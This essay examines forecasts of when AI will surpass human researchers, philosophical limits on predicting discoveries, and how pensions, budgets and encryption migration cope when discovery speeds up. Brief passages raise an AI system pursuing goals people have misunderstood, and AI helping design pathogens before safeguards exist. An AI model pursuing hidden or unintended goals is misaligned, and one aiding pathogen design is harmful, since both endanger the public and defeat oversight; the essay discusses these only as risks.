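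Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left, and his prediction will hold if Lifland and colleagues or Patel are right. But the range spanned 25 years, and he also wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the then-current ones.

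More recently, careful forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made, debated and revised predictions. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute later compared their predictions with what AI had achieved by mid-2025.

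| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The actual best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

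Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Superforecasters have the best general record, but they did worse than the experts on all four questions, perhaps because they gave more weight to how slowly most things change.

Simon predicted that machines would do every kind of human work, while the tournament asked about particular tests with clear scores. Forecasters seem to have expected broadly capable AI too early, but underestimated how quickly AI would master a well-defined test once developers targeted it. FrontierMath, which went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months, fits the second pattern. A superhuman AI researcher falls between the two cases, because much of AI R&D produces measurable results but choosing what to work on does not. Past errors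 therefore give no simple rule for moving the 2027 forecasts earlier or later.

The AI Futures Project's record is also mixed, although it is better than most. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 description of the next five years of AI was remarkably accurate overall, but AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025 as he had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. Four months after that revision, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that the amount by which AI was speeding up AI progress was five months ahead of their scenario.

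### Why the dates keep moving

People sometimes disagree about a date because they are predicting different things. Mowshowitz lists six events that "timelines" can refer to, from the development of a particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. Small changes in wording can also matter. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. When it asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. Every occupation consists of tasks, so the two forecasts can't both be right, and the 69-year gap between them is much larger than most disagreements between forecasters.

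The AI Futures Project defines its milestones precisely, but its forecast dates for them have moved. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, every member thought such a system was likely in 2027.

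Lifland and colleagues were sensible to change their forecast in response to METR's report, but the evidence should have been very surprising to them. They worked out from the report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model was too confident. The forecasters looked for the fault in their model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

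They also estimated the date in several other ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its R&D is automated gave late 2027, and extending what employees say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

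The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data and assumptions. Most rely on METR's assessment, on figures Anthropic has published about itself, or on both. They also assume that recent trends will continue until full automation. If the last few parts of AI research prove much harder to automate than the first, almost all of these estimates will be too early.

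Outsiders cannot easily check the shared evidence because METR could not publish most of the material behind its conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, and so had to rely on the same published summary as everyone else. If that summary is misleading, many apparently separate forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

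Trends also change pace, often for reasons forecasters can describe without being able to predict when the change will happen. Greenblatt thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but the horizons fell short. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 from its new rate of tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets. In November, the rate was still tenfold a year. Ord expects growth in compute to slow eventually too, because some of it came from moving existing chip production to AI, which companies can do only once.

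People can also make a forecast fail by acting on it. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 dates partly to argue for a pause in development. If governments and companies agreed to pause, a superhuman AI researcher might arrive years later than forecast, even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly. Ord says that confusing what could happen with what will happen is among the most common mistakes in this field.

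### How much weight the dates deserve

A single median date, such as August 2027, deserves very little weight. The same group's forecasts have moved by a year or more within months, and small differences in the pace of progress shift the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year by two years. Probabilities are more useful. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. A planner with no reason to trust one over the other should use about one in three, which is high enough to take into account but not to stake an organisation on.

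The disagreement between Lifland and colleagues and Ord matters most for short plans, such as a budget that ends in 2028. It matters much less for a pension fund or a power station that has to work in 2040, because even Ord's median is 2038. Some people are more sceptical than Ord, but someone planning that far ahead would need a good reason to assume that AI will not have at least doubled the pace of science by then.

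Longer projects can still be worthwhile even if AI is likely to surpass human research soon. Ord suggests that the chance of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. It would still be better than a one-year project if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much.

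## Can people predict what a better discoverer will find?

Forecasters disagree about when AI will surpass human research, but planners also want to know what AI would then discover. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict even what human researchers will discover. The book argues against theories such as Marxism that use supposed laws of history to predict its course.

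### Popper's argument and its limits

Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface, gives the argument in five steps. The first three do most of the work:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

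Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He admitted that this was not a proof. In a separate work published in 1982, he tried to prove that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

Popper held that the argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge shapes it, so economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, neither of which is true of modern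 society.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it, but this doesn't show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor could tell students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but the exam might contain no such questions. The objection is correct but barely weakens Popper's argument, because history is strong evidence for the missing premise that there will be new knowledge. The article concedes that unforeseen discoveries will probably influence history.

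The third step has a more serious gap, because unpredictable discoveries make something unpredictable only if it depends heavily on them. The number of schools a town needs in ten years will depend somewhat on new knowledge, but much more on how many children are born there.

Popper's argument applies to human discovery as well as to AI. Planners in 1957 could not foresee the internet, but they built roads and ran pension schemes that worked well enough, because much of what those plans depended on changed slowly. AI could increase how much is discovered during the life of a plan. If it produced a century's worth of progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, predicting technology ten years ahead could become about as hard as predicting it a hundred years ahead is now.

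### Can anyone predict an invention without making it?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an example in *After Virtue* (1981) that makes the second step plausible. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the speaker has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents the wheel, because predicting a new idea in detail requires having the idea.

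The discovery of Neptune shows the same thing in science. The orbit of Uranus did not match Newton's theory, so Adams and Le Verrier each assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing it and calculated where that planet must be. Galle then found it there. Adams and Le Verrier had predicted a discovery in detail, but they had done most of the work of discovery in making the prediction.

Vaguer predictions avoid this problem. According to Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television without knowing how to build a set. Mathematicians make similar predictions when they state a conjecture. Valiant was right that VP and VNP differ, but Erdős was wrong about unit distances, and hardly anyone expected number theory to settle that problem.

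People can often name questions that a better discoverer will answer, and sometimes guess the answers, but they can rarely guess the methods. They can do none of this for questions that nobody has thought of. If Ord is right that the most important advances in mathematics create new questions, the most important discoveries will also be the hardest to predict.

MacIntyre thought new ideas were one of four sources of unpredictability. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book, lists the others as people's uncertainty about their own future choices, the incomplete information they have when competing with each other, and pure chance. All of these affect AI research too. For example, a rumour led OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems, and nobody could have predicted that rumour from the state of mathematics.

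### Vinge's stronger claim

Popper's argument applies to future knowledge whoever discovers it. Vinge (1993) went further, arguing that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching a singularity, after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge pointed out that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds. The remark is also about how much life would change, and people can sometimes foresee even very large changes.

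To support his claim, Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the rise of humans. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. No chimpanzee could have predicted agriculture, but people, unlike chimpanzees, have general theories, such as physics, that apply to situations nobody has seen. They may therefore be able to predict more about their successors than chimpanzees could about humans.

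Vinge also reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology. This is weak evidence, because a novelist needs a detailed, believable world, while a planner may need only a rough estimate of electricity demand.

How much people could foresee may depend on the kind of superhuman mind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" to mean one that is also better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it were sped up enough to live through a thousand years of experience. If AI is mostly faster than people, it will probably find many things they would have found eventually, so today's research plans are a reasonable guide to what it will find, but not to when. If it thinks in ways people cannot, those plans are a much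 poorer guide. The 2026 proofs look more like the first case, because they answered old questions and drew on mathematics that specialists recognised.

Vinge was inconsistent about whether everything beyond the singularity is unknowable. In the same 1993 paper, he argued that people could set initial conditions that would make a bad outcome less likely, which assumes they can predict something about the consequences. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond the singularity only as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". That claim is much easier to defend, but it does not specify what people can still predict.

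### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

According to LessWrong's page on Vinge's idea, you can't always predict what a superintelligence would do, because if you could, you would be a superintelligence yourself.

Anyone who could predict every move of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, could play as well as Stockfish by making those moves. An ordinary player therefore can't predict all its moves, but can be very confident that it will win.

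Chess players even have a formula for this. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))*

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. As the gap grows, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds it harder to understand how the stronger one wins. LessWrong extends this to superintelligence, arguing that if people can predict its goals, they can also predict that it will probably achieve them, without knowing how.

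This reply depends on knowing the goal, which the rules of chess define. In research, people may know the goal without knowing what the result will be. Someone who completely trusted OpenAI's agents could have predicted that they would settle the Navier–Stokes problem, but not which way. The goal also has to be achievable. Stockfish can't force a win from a hopeless position, and no researcher, however intelligent, can find a cheap catalyst if none exists.

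People might also be wrong about what an AI system is trying to do. If so, the more capable the system is, the more confidently they would predict the wrong outcome.

### What stays predictable?

Several kinds of prediction would remain useful even if AI discovered far more than people could follow. The table lists each one and the main reason it might fail.

| Kind of prediction | Example | How it could fail |
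|---|---|---|
| Events that research hardly affects | The date of an eclipse in 2040 | Almost nothing could change it |
| Proved impossibilities | No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop | An easier version of the problem may be good enough |
| Physical limits | No signal will travel faster than light | Current physics may be wrong |
| Outcomes that a capable system aims at | AI will settle more of the well-known open problems in mathematics | The goal may be unachievable, or people may have misunderstood it |
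| Aggregate trends | The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years | The conditions behind the trend may change |

A correct proof stays correct no matter how clever later mathematicians are, but people often think an impossibility proof rules out more than it does. For example, programmers have built checkers that work for many useful programs, even though a perfect checker for all programs is impossible.

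Physical limits are slightly less secure because they rest on experiments. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but it gives almost the same answers for most of the motions that astronomers had measured. Future physics will probably also agree with current physics wherever experimenters have tested current physics thoroughly. Planners should not mistake the best that engineers have achieved for a physical limit, though. For example, a better discoverer might find a way to make batteries that store more energy than today's best.

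Predictions from trends are the least secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Popper's distinction between a law, which holds universally, and a trend, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Moore's law has held only because the chip industry kept adding researchers. AI would change this kind of condition, so trends that depend on research deserve less trust than trends in the number of people reaching retirement age, for example.

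Specific inventions, their order and their side effects remain mostly unpredictable. Nobody in 2000 could have predicted the order in which people or machines would solve the Millennium Prize problems. Order matters in technology because one invention may be useless until another arrives. Side effects are even harder to predict because they depend on what people do with an invention, so people could expect television without knowing how it would change elections.

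Conditional predictions can fill part of this gap. If someone finds a way to store electricity at a tenth of today's cost, solar power will be worth more on winter evenings. An energy company can work this out without knowing the chemistry.

### Could AI predict its own discoveries?

People might ask the AI what it will find, but Popper's claim about predictors covers machines too. Any predictor that is part of the world it predicts also faces a related limit. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that if fixed laws determine everything, an observer outside the universe could in principle predict every future state, but an observer inside it could not. Suppose, for example, that someone connects a lamp to an AI system so that the lamp turns on whenever the system announces it will be off, and turns off whenever the system announces it will be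 on. The system cannot announce a correct prediction about the lamp, however intelligent it is.

These limits apply to complete and detailed prediction, so an AI system could still make useful statistical forecasts about itself. OpenAI's model at least partly solved about 9% of the open problems it tried, and it would probably do the same for a similar share of another 4,000 like them, even if nobody could predict which ones.

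A better discoverer can predict what a worse one will find by finding it first. Google's AI co-scientist did something like this when it suggested the Imperial College team's unpublished explanation. An AI that had surpassed human research could perhaps tell people what they would otherwise have discovered in twenty years, but people could not predict the AI's discoveries in this way.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that no intelligence can get around another limit, which he calls computational irreducibility. For some systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. Wolfram thinks of everything that happens as a computation. He proposes that a predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than those of the system it is trying to predict, so it can't, in general, work out the result in fewer steps. But he also argues that every irreducible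 system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with much less work. Science mostly studies these pockets.

Wolfram tested whether a neural network with about 800,000 parameters could find such shortcuts in a cellular automaton's changing grid of cells. He trained it on 32 million examples to predict the second half of a pattern from the first. It did well where the pattern was simple, but was usually only roughly right where it was complicated. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off.

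This network is small by current standards, and the experiment can't show what a much larger one would find. The general idea of irreducibility is still plausible, but it only rules out shortcuts, and a fast enough computer can work through every step of some slow processes before they happen. For research, irreducibility suggests that an AI's quickest way to learn what it will discover may often be to do the research, which is close to MacIntyre's point about the wheel.

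### Do better models see much further ahead?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. It argues that this ability may grow only linearly as knowledge grows exponentially. If so, superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at both.

The paper's main example is a chaotic equation, one in which tiny differences at the start soon become large:

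*next value = (current value)² − 1.9*

Suppose the value is the position of an object in metres, and it changes once a second. If someone measures the starting position to within one ten-billionth of a metre, the prediction fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times as accurate extends this only to 74 seconds. The reason is that errors multiply:

*forecast length ≈ ln(acceptable error ÷ starting error) ÷ growth rate of the error*

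Here each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only about four seconds. Even with measurements accurate to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable length, the forecast would reach only about three times as far as the first one. Although the exact path is unpredictable, anyone can predict without precise measurement that the value will always stay between −2 and 2.

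The paper also argues from chess. In 100 positions, the researchers let Stockfish examine more and more possible continuations. Beyond about half a million, doubling the number changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. However, this measures the effect of more searching by the same program, not of greater understanding. As the paper mentions, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match, and it did so by judging positions differently, not by examining more of them. Even 5% matters, since the paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

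Weather forecasting is a good test of both Wolfram's argument and this paper's, because the atmosphere is chaotic and forecasters have decades of results. Since the 1980s, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, while forecasters' computing power has grown many thousandfold. This matches the equation, which implies that exponential effort produces linear gains. The paper cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data become. Even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict in March whether it will rain on a particular afternoon in June.

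But the history of forecasting also shows why better models are valuable. An extra day's warning gives a city more time to evacuate before a storm. Forecasters have also found shortcuts of the kind Wolfram describes. AI models trained on past weather can produce a ten-day forecast in minutes, while conventional simulations take hours on a supercomputer. Forecasters have also found things to predict that are more predictable than the weather on a given day. They can forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, months ahead, far beyond the limit for local weather, because the ocean changes slowly.

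The paper's mathematics is sound, but its conclusion is too strong. People and machines can often achieve a goal without a long forecast. A driver can cross a country by looking a few hundred metres ahead and correcting the steering. Many discoveries also require no prediction of events. The AI systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the unit-distance problem did not have to predict anything chaotic.

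El Niño was predictable before anyone noticed why, and a better discoverer would probably find more things like it. People can't list them in advance, because finding out that something is predictable is itself a discovery.

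## What happens to institutions when discovery outpaces their plans?

Institutions can cope with unpredictable discoveries as long as few important ones arrive before a plan ends. A health ministry planning hospitals for the next decade assumes nobody will soon cure the diseases its wards treat. A bank buying card readers assumes nobody will find a quick way to break their encryption before it replaces them. Planners rarely write these assumptions down because they come from long experience of how often research upsets plans. If the pace of research changes, that experience becomes misleading.

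### How much shorter would plans have to be?

Suppose a discovery that would wreck a certain kind of plan arrives on average once in 25 years. If these discoveries arrive independently of each other and at a constant rate, the chance that a plan escapes them all is

*chance of escape = e^(−length of plan ÷ average time between discoveries)*

where e is about 2.718. A ten-year plan escapes with probability e^(−0.4), or 67%. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, the average time between discoveries falls to two and a half years, and the chance of escape falls to e^(−4), or about 2%. To get back to 67%, the plan would have to last only one year.

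| Pace of discovery | A ten-year plan escapes | A thirty-year commitment escapes | Length of plan that escapes 67% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 67% | 30% | 10 years |
| 2.25 times as fast | 41% | 7% | 4.4 years |
| 10 times as fast | 2% | Under 0.001% | 1 year |

The middle row uses Jones's figure for how fast research would go if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Even that modest speed-up more than halves the safe length of a plan.

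The 25 years is only an illustration, as the right number depends on the plan. Both assumptions are also simplifications. The pace of discovery would probably rise during a plan instead of jumping at the start. If it rose by the same amount each year, from today's level to ten times that over the ten years, the plan would have an 11% chance of avoiding disruption. Discoveries also tend to arrive in clusters, because one often opens the way to others. For the same average number of discoveries, clustering lets more plans avoid disruption, but the rest are disrupted several times in quick succession.

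Even at today's pace, thirty-year commitments usually meet at least one such discovery, yet many pension schemes and electricity grids have lasted much longer. They survive because people revise them, so the time a revision takes matters as much as the length of the plan. If an institution needs two years to replace a broken plan, there is an 8% chance at today's pace of discovery that another discovery breaks the replacement before it is ready. At ten times that pace, the chance is 55%.

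### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

In late 2026, AI systems made discoveries relevant to one of the longest technical plans governments and companies had under way. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and newer methods rely on a problem about points on elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

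Nobody has built a quantum computer that large, but replacing the world's encryption takes so long that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for new methods in 2016. Cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates, and NIST published the first standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

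Institutions then had to install the new methods. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order to protect existing infrastructure against quantum computers (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). The order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The most important systems had to change how they agree on encryption keys by 2030 and how they make digital signatures by 2031. On 27 October, NIST issued a roadmap for turning the standards into a plan for the switch (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The project would take 19 years from the first invitation to the last deadline. If plan-breaking discoveries came once every 25 years on average, it would have had a 47% chance of finishing before one occurred.

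The new standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, someone can hide a secret by moving slightly away from a grid point, and an attacker struggles to find the original point. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the methods efficient but might also help an attacker. In November an unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns.

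Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. They belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice. If the number of structured blocks in the lattice stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each block. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth. If the running time were exactly *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2^64 to 2^81 steps, whereas a running time of 2^*n* steps would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

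Those figures leave out enormous factors that make the attack impractical. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are still far from practical. The improvement also doesn't apply directly to how engineers strengthen the standards, which is by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256.

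CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon but advised institutions to continue the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also advised them to combine methods that rely on different mathematics and to design systems so that engineers can replace any one method quickly. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

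A different set of discoveries did upset the timetables. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the switch immediately. The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

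Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the most widely used elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. However, Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not say this in its guidance, and that none of the listed methods is approved for US national security systems anyway.

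The new standards and the decision to switch to them stayed the same, but the dates had to change. Five weeks after publishing its roadmap, NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move and called for new estimates of how long the old methods will remain adequate. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST will soon bring forward the dates for retiring those methods. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned.

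The plan held up partly through luck. Its designers were preparing for quantum computers, but the replacement also protects against the weaknesses that AI found because it uses different mathematics. If the unpublished discoveries had broken structured lattices instead, institutions would have had far fewer finished alternatives. The discoveries also came close together, so the assumption that they arrive independently looks poor here. CIRG mentions another recent group of attacks, this one on structured lattices, that run on ordinary computers and use an OpenAI result on how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems.

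Bringing a deadline forward also has limits. Messages sent today may have to stay secret for decades, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A hospital that switches to new encryption in 2035 and must protect its records for 20 years depends on the old encryption until 2055. Switching in 2027 would move that date to 2047, but it wouldn't protect records copied in 2026. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could also take important systems offline.

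### When threats speed up more than remedies

Institutions that deal with encryption were fortunate to have a remedy before the threat existed. Chan and colleagues worry about fields where AI speeds up a threat much more than the response to it. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. This could be worse if an AI system that can help design a pathogen arrives before there are good safeguards against its misuse.

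A rule from the study of queues shows how much this matters:

*average number of unanswered threats = new threats per year × years needed to answer each one*

Suppose a dangerous new disease appears once every ten years, and a vaccine takes one year to design and another to make and deliver. On average, 0.2 of these diseases would be without an available vaccine at any time. If AI made new diseases appear ten times as often and sped up vaccine design tenfold, but production and delivery still took a year, the average would rise to 1.1. Society would be much less safe, even though each vaccine would arrive almost twice as quickly. If production and delivery also became ten times as fast, the average would stay at 0.2.

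Chan and colleagues think that remedies could keep pace with threats in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity. That seems right for flaws that a software update can fix, but switching to new encryption is harder. Engineers have had the replacement since 2024 and still need years to find and change every system that uses the old methods. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that some equipment organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later. In those cases, the owner has to replace the hardware.

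Decisions can fall behind in the same way. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the political events of the century after 1925, as well as its technology, compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a single year. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

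If everything sped up tenfold, people would also think and talk ten times as fast, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining instead that technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions with fixed schedules would also have less time to respond to each change. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a parliament elected for four years would govern through forty years' worth of technical change.

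The exercise probably exaggerates how much of a crisis would speed up, because faster research does not by itself make ships and armies move faster. AI advisers could also help leaders understand their options sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional calendars would still limit good decisions. They also expect that there would no longer be time to improve institutions by trial and error over a human lifetime, which is how people have improved most of them.

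### Pensions, budgets, schools and infrastructure

Governments make many promises that depend less on any single invention than on how fast the whole economy grows. Long-term interest rates are useful here because they show what investors expect, and because planners use them to compare money now with money later. In a standard economic model,

*real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption*

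where γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a lean present and a rich future. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate after inflation is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10%, it would be 11%, because few people save for a future in which they will be rich anyway.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to test forecasts of AI. They argued that investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon would push long-term rates up, and that investors who expected it to kill everyone would do the same, since saving would be pointless. Because rates were low at the time, the economists concluded that markets expected neither outcome within 30 years.

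That inference is weaker than it appears. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a talk at the Bank of England, describes two opposing effects on the natural interest rate, the rate that neither overheats the economy nor slows it down. Companies push it up by borrowing to build data centres, while workers who fear for their jobs push it down by saving more. A low rate could mean that people expect AI to change a great deal and are frightened of it. Korinek, who works with Anthropic as well as at the University of Virginia, does not measure either effect, so even the direction is uncertain during the transition. Korinek expects the rate to be set in the longer run by machines that build more machines. If each machine produced 30% of its own value a year and lost 10% to wear, the rate would be 20%.

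Small changes in the rate have a large effect on long commitments. The table shows how much someone would have to invest today to have $100 later, after inflation.

| Real interest rate | $100 in 10 years | $100 in 30 years | $100 in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $91 | $74 | $67 |
| 2% | $82 | $55 | $45 |
| 5% | $61 | $23 | $14 |

A pension fund that has promised payments in 30 years would need less than half as much money today if the interest rate rose from 2% to 5%, and about a third more if it fell to 1%. Medical discoveries could raise its costs too. If people who now spend 20 years in retirement lived five years longer, each pension would cost about 19% more at a 2% interest rate. New treatments need years of trials, so a fund would probably have some warning, but it has already made promises to people who are 40 today.

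Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, so they could lose revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and profits 40%, and the government taxes them at 30% and 15%. It collects 24% of national income. If AI reduced the share of wages to 40%, the government would collect 21%, and the economy would have to be about 14% larger to bring in the same amount. AI might well produce that much growth, but if wages fell several years before the growth came, revenue would drop just as more people needed support. Korinek recommends social insurance that does not depend on having a job, and expects government spending to deal with such a shock better than central banks could.

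Education takes years of people's lives as well as money. In Jones's patent data, inventors in nearly every field were about 29 when they made their first invention, so someone who starts university at 18 and hopes to invent things is making an eleven-year plan. If a plan-breaking discovery comes every 25 years on average, the chance that none comes during those eleven years is 64%, and at ten times that pace it falls to 1%. Much of an education stays useful after such a discovery, since a chemist whose speciality disappears can still design an experiment, but faster discovery weakens the case for long, narrow training.

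Training fewer experts in response would be risky. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in AI systems. A university that closes a department in a year may need a decade to produce new specialists. Korinek includes overseeing AI among the few kinds of work that might always need people.

Long-lived infrastructure combines several of these risks. A reservoir that will save a city $100 million in 40 years is worth $45 million today at an interest rate of 2%, but only $14 million at 5%. Higher rates could therefore make it a poor investment even if no discovery made it obsolete. A dam can't be swapped the way an encryption method can, but the date of purchase now matters for equipment that contains encryption. A rule requiring new methods in US national security systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, and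 recent discoveries have made the ability to swap methods the real test of readiness, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

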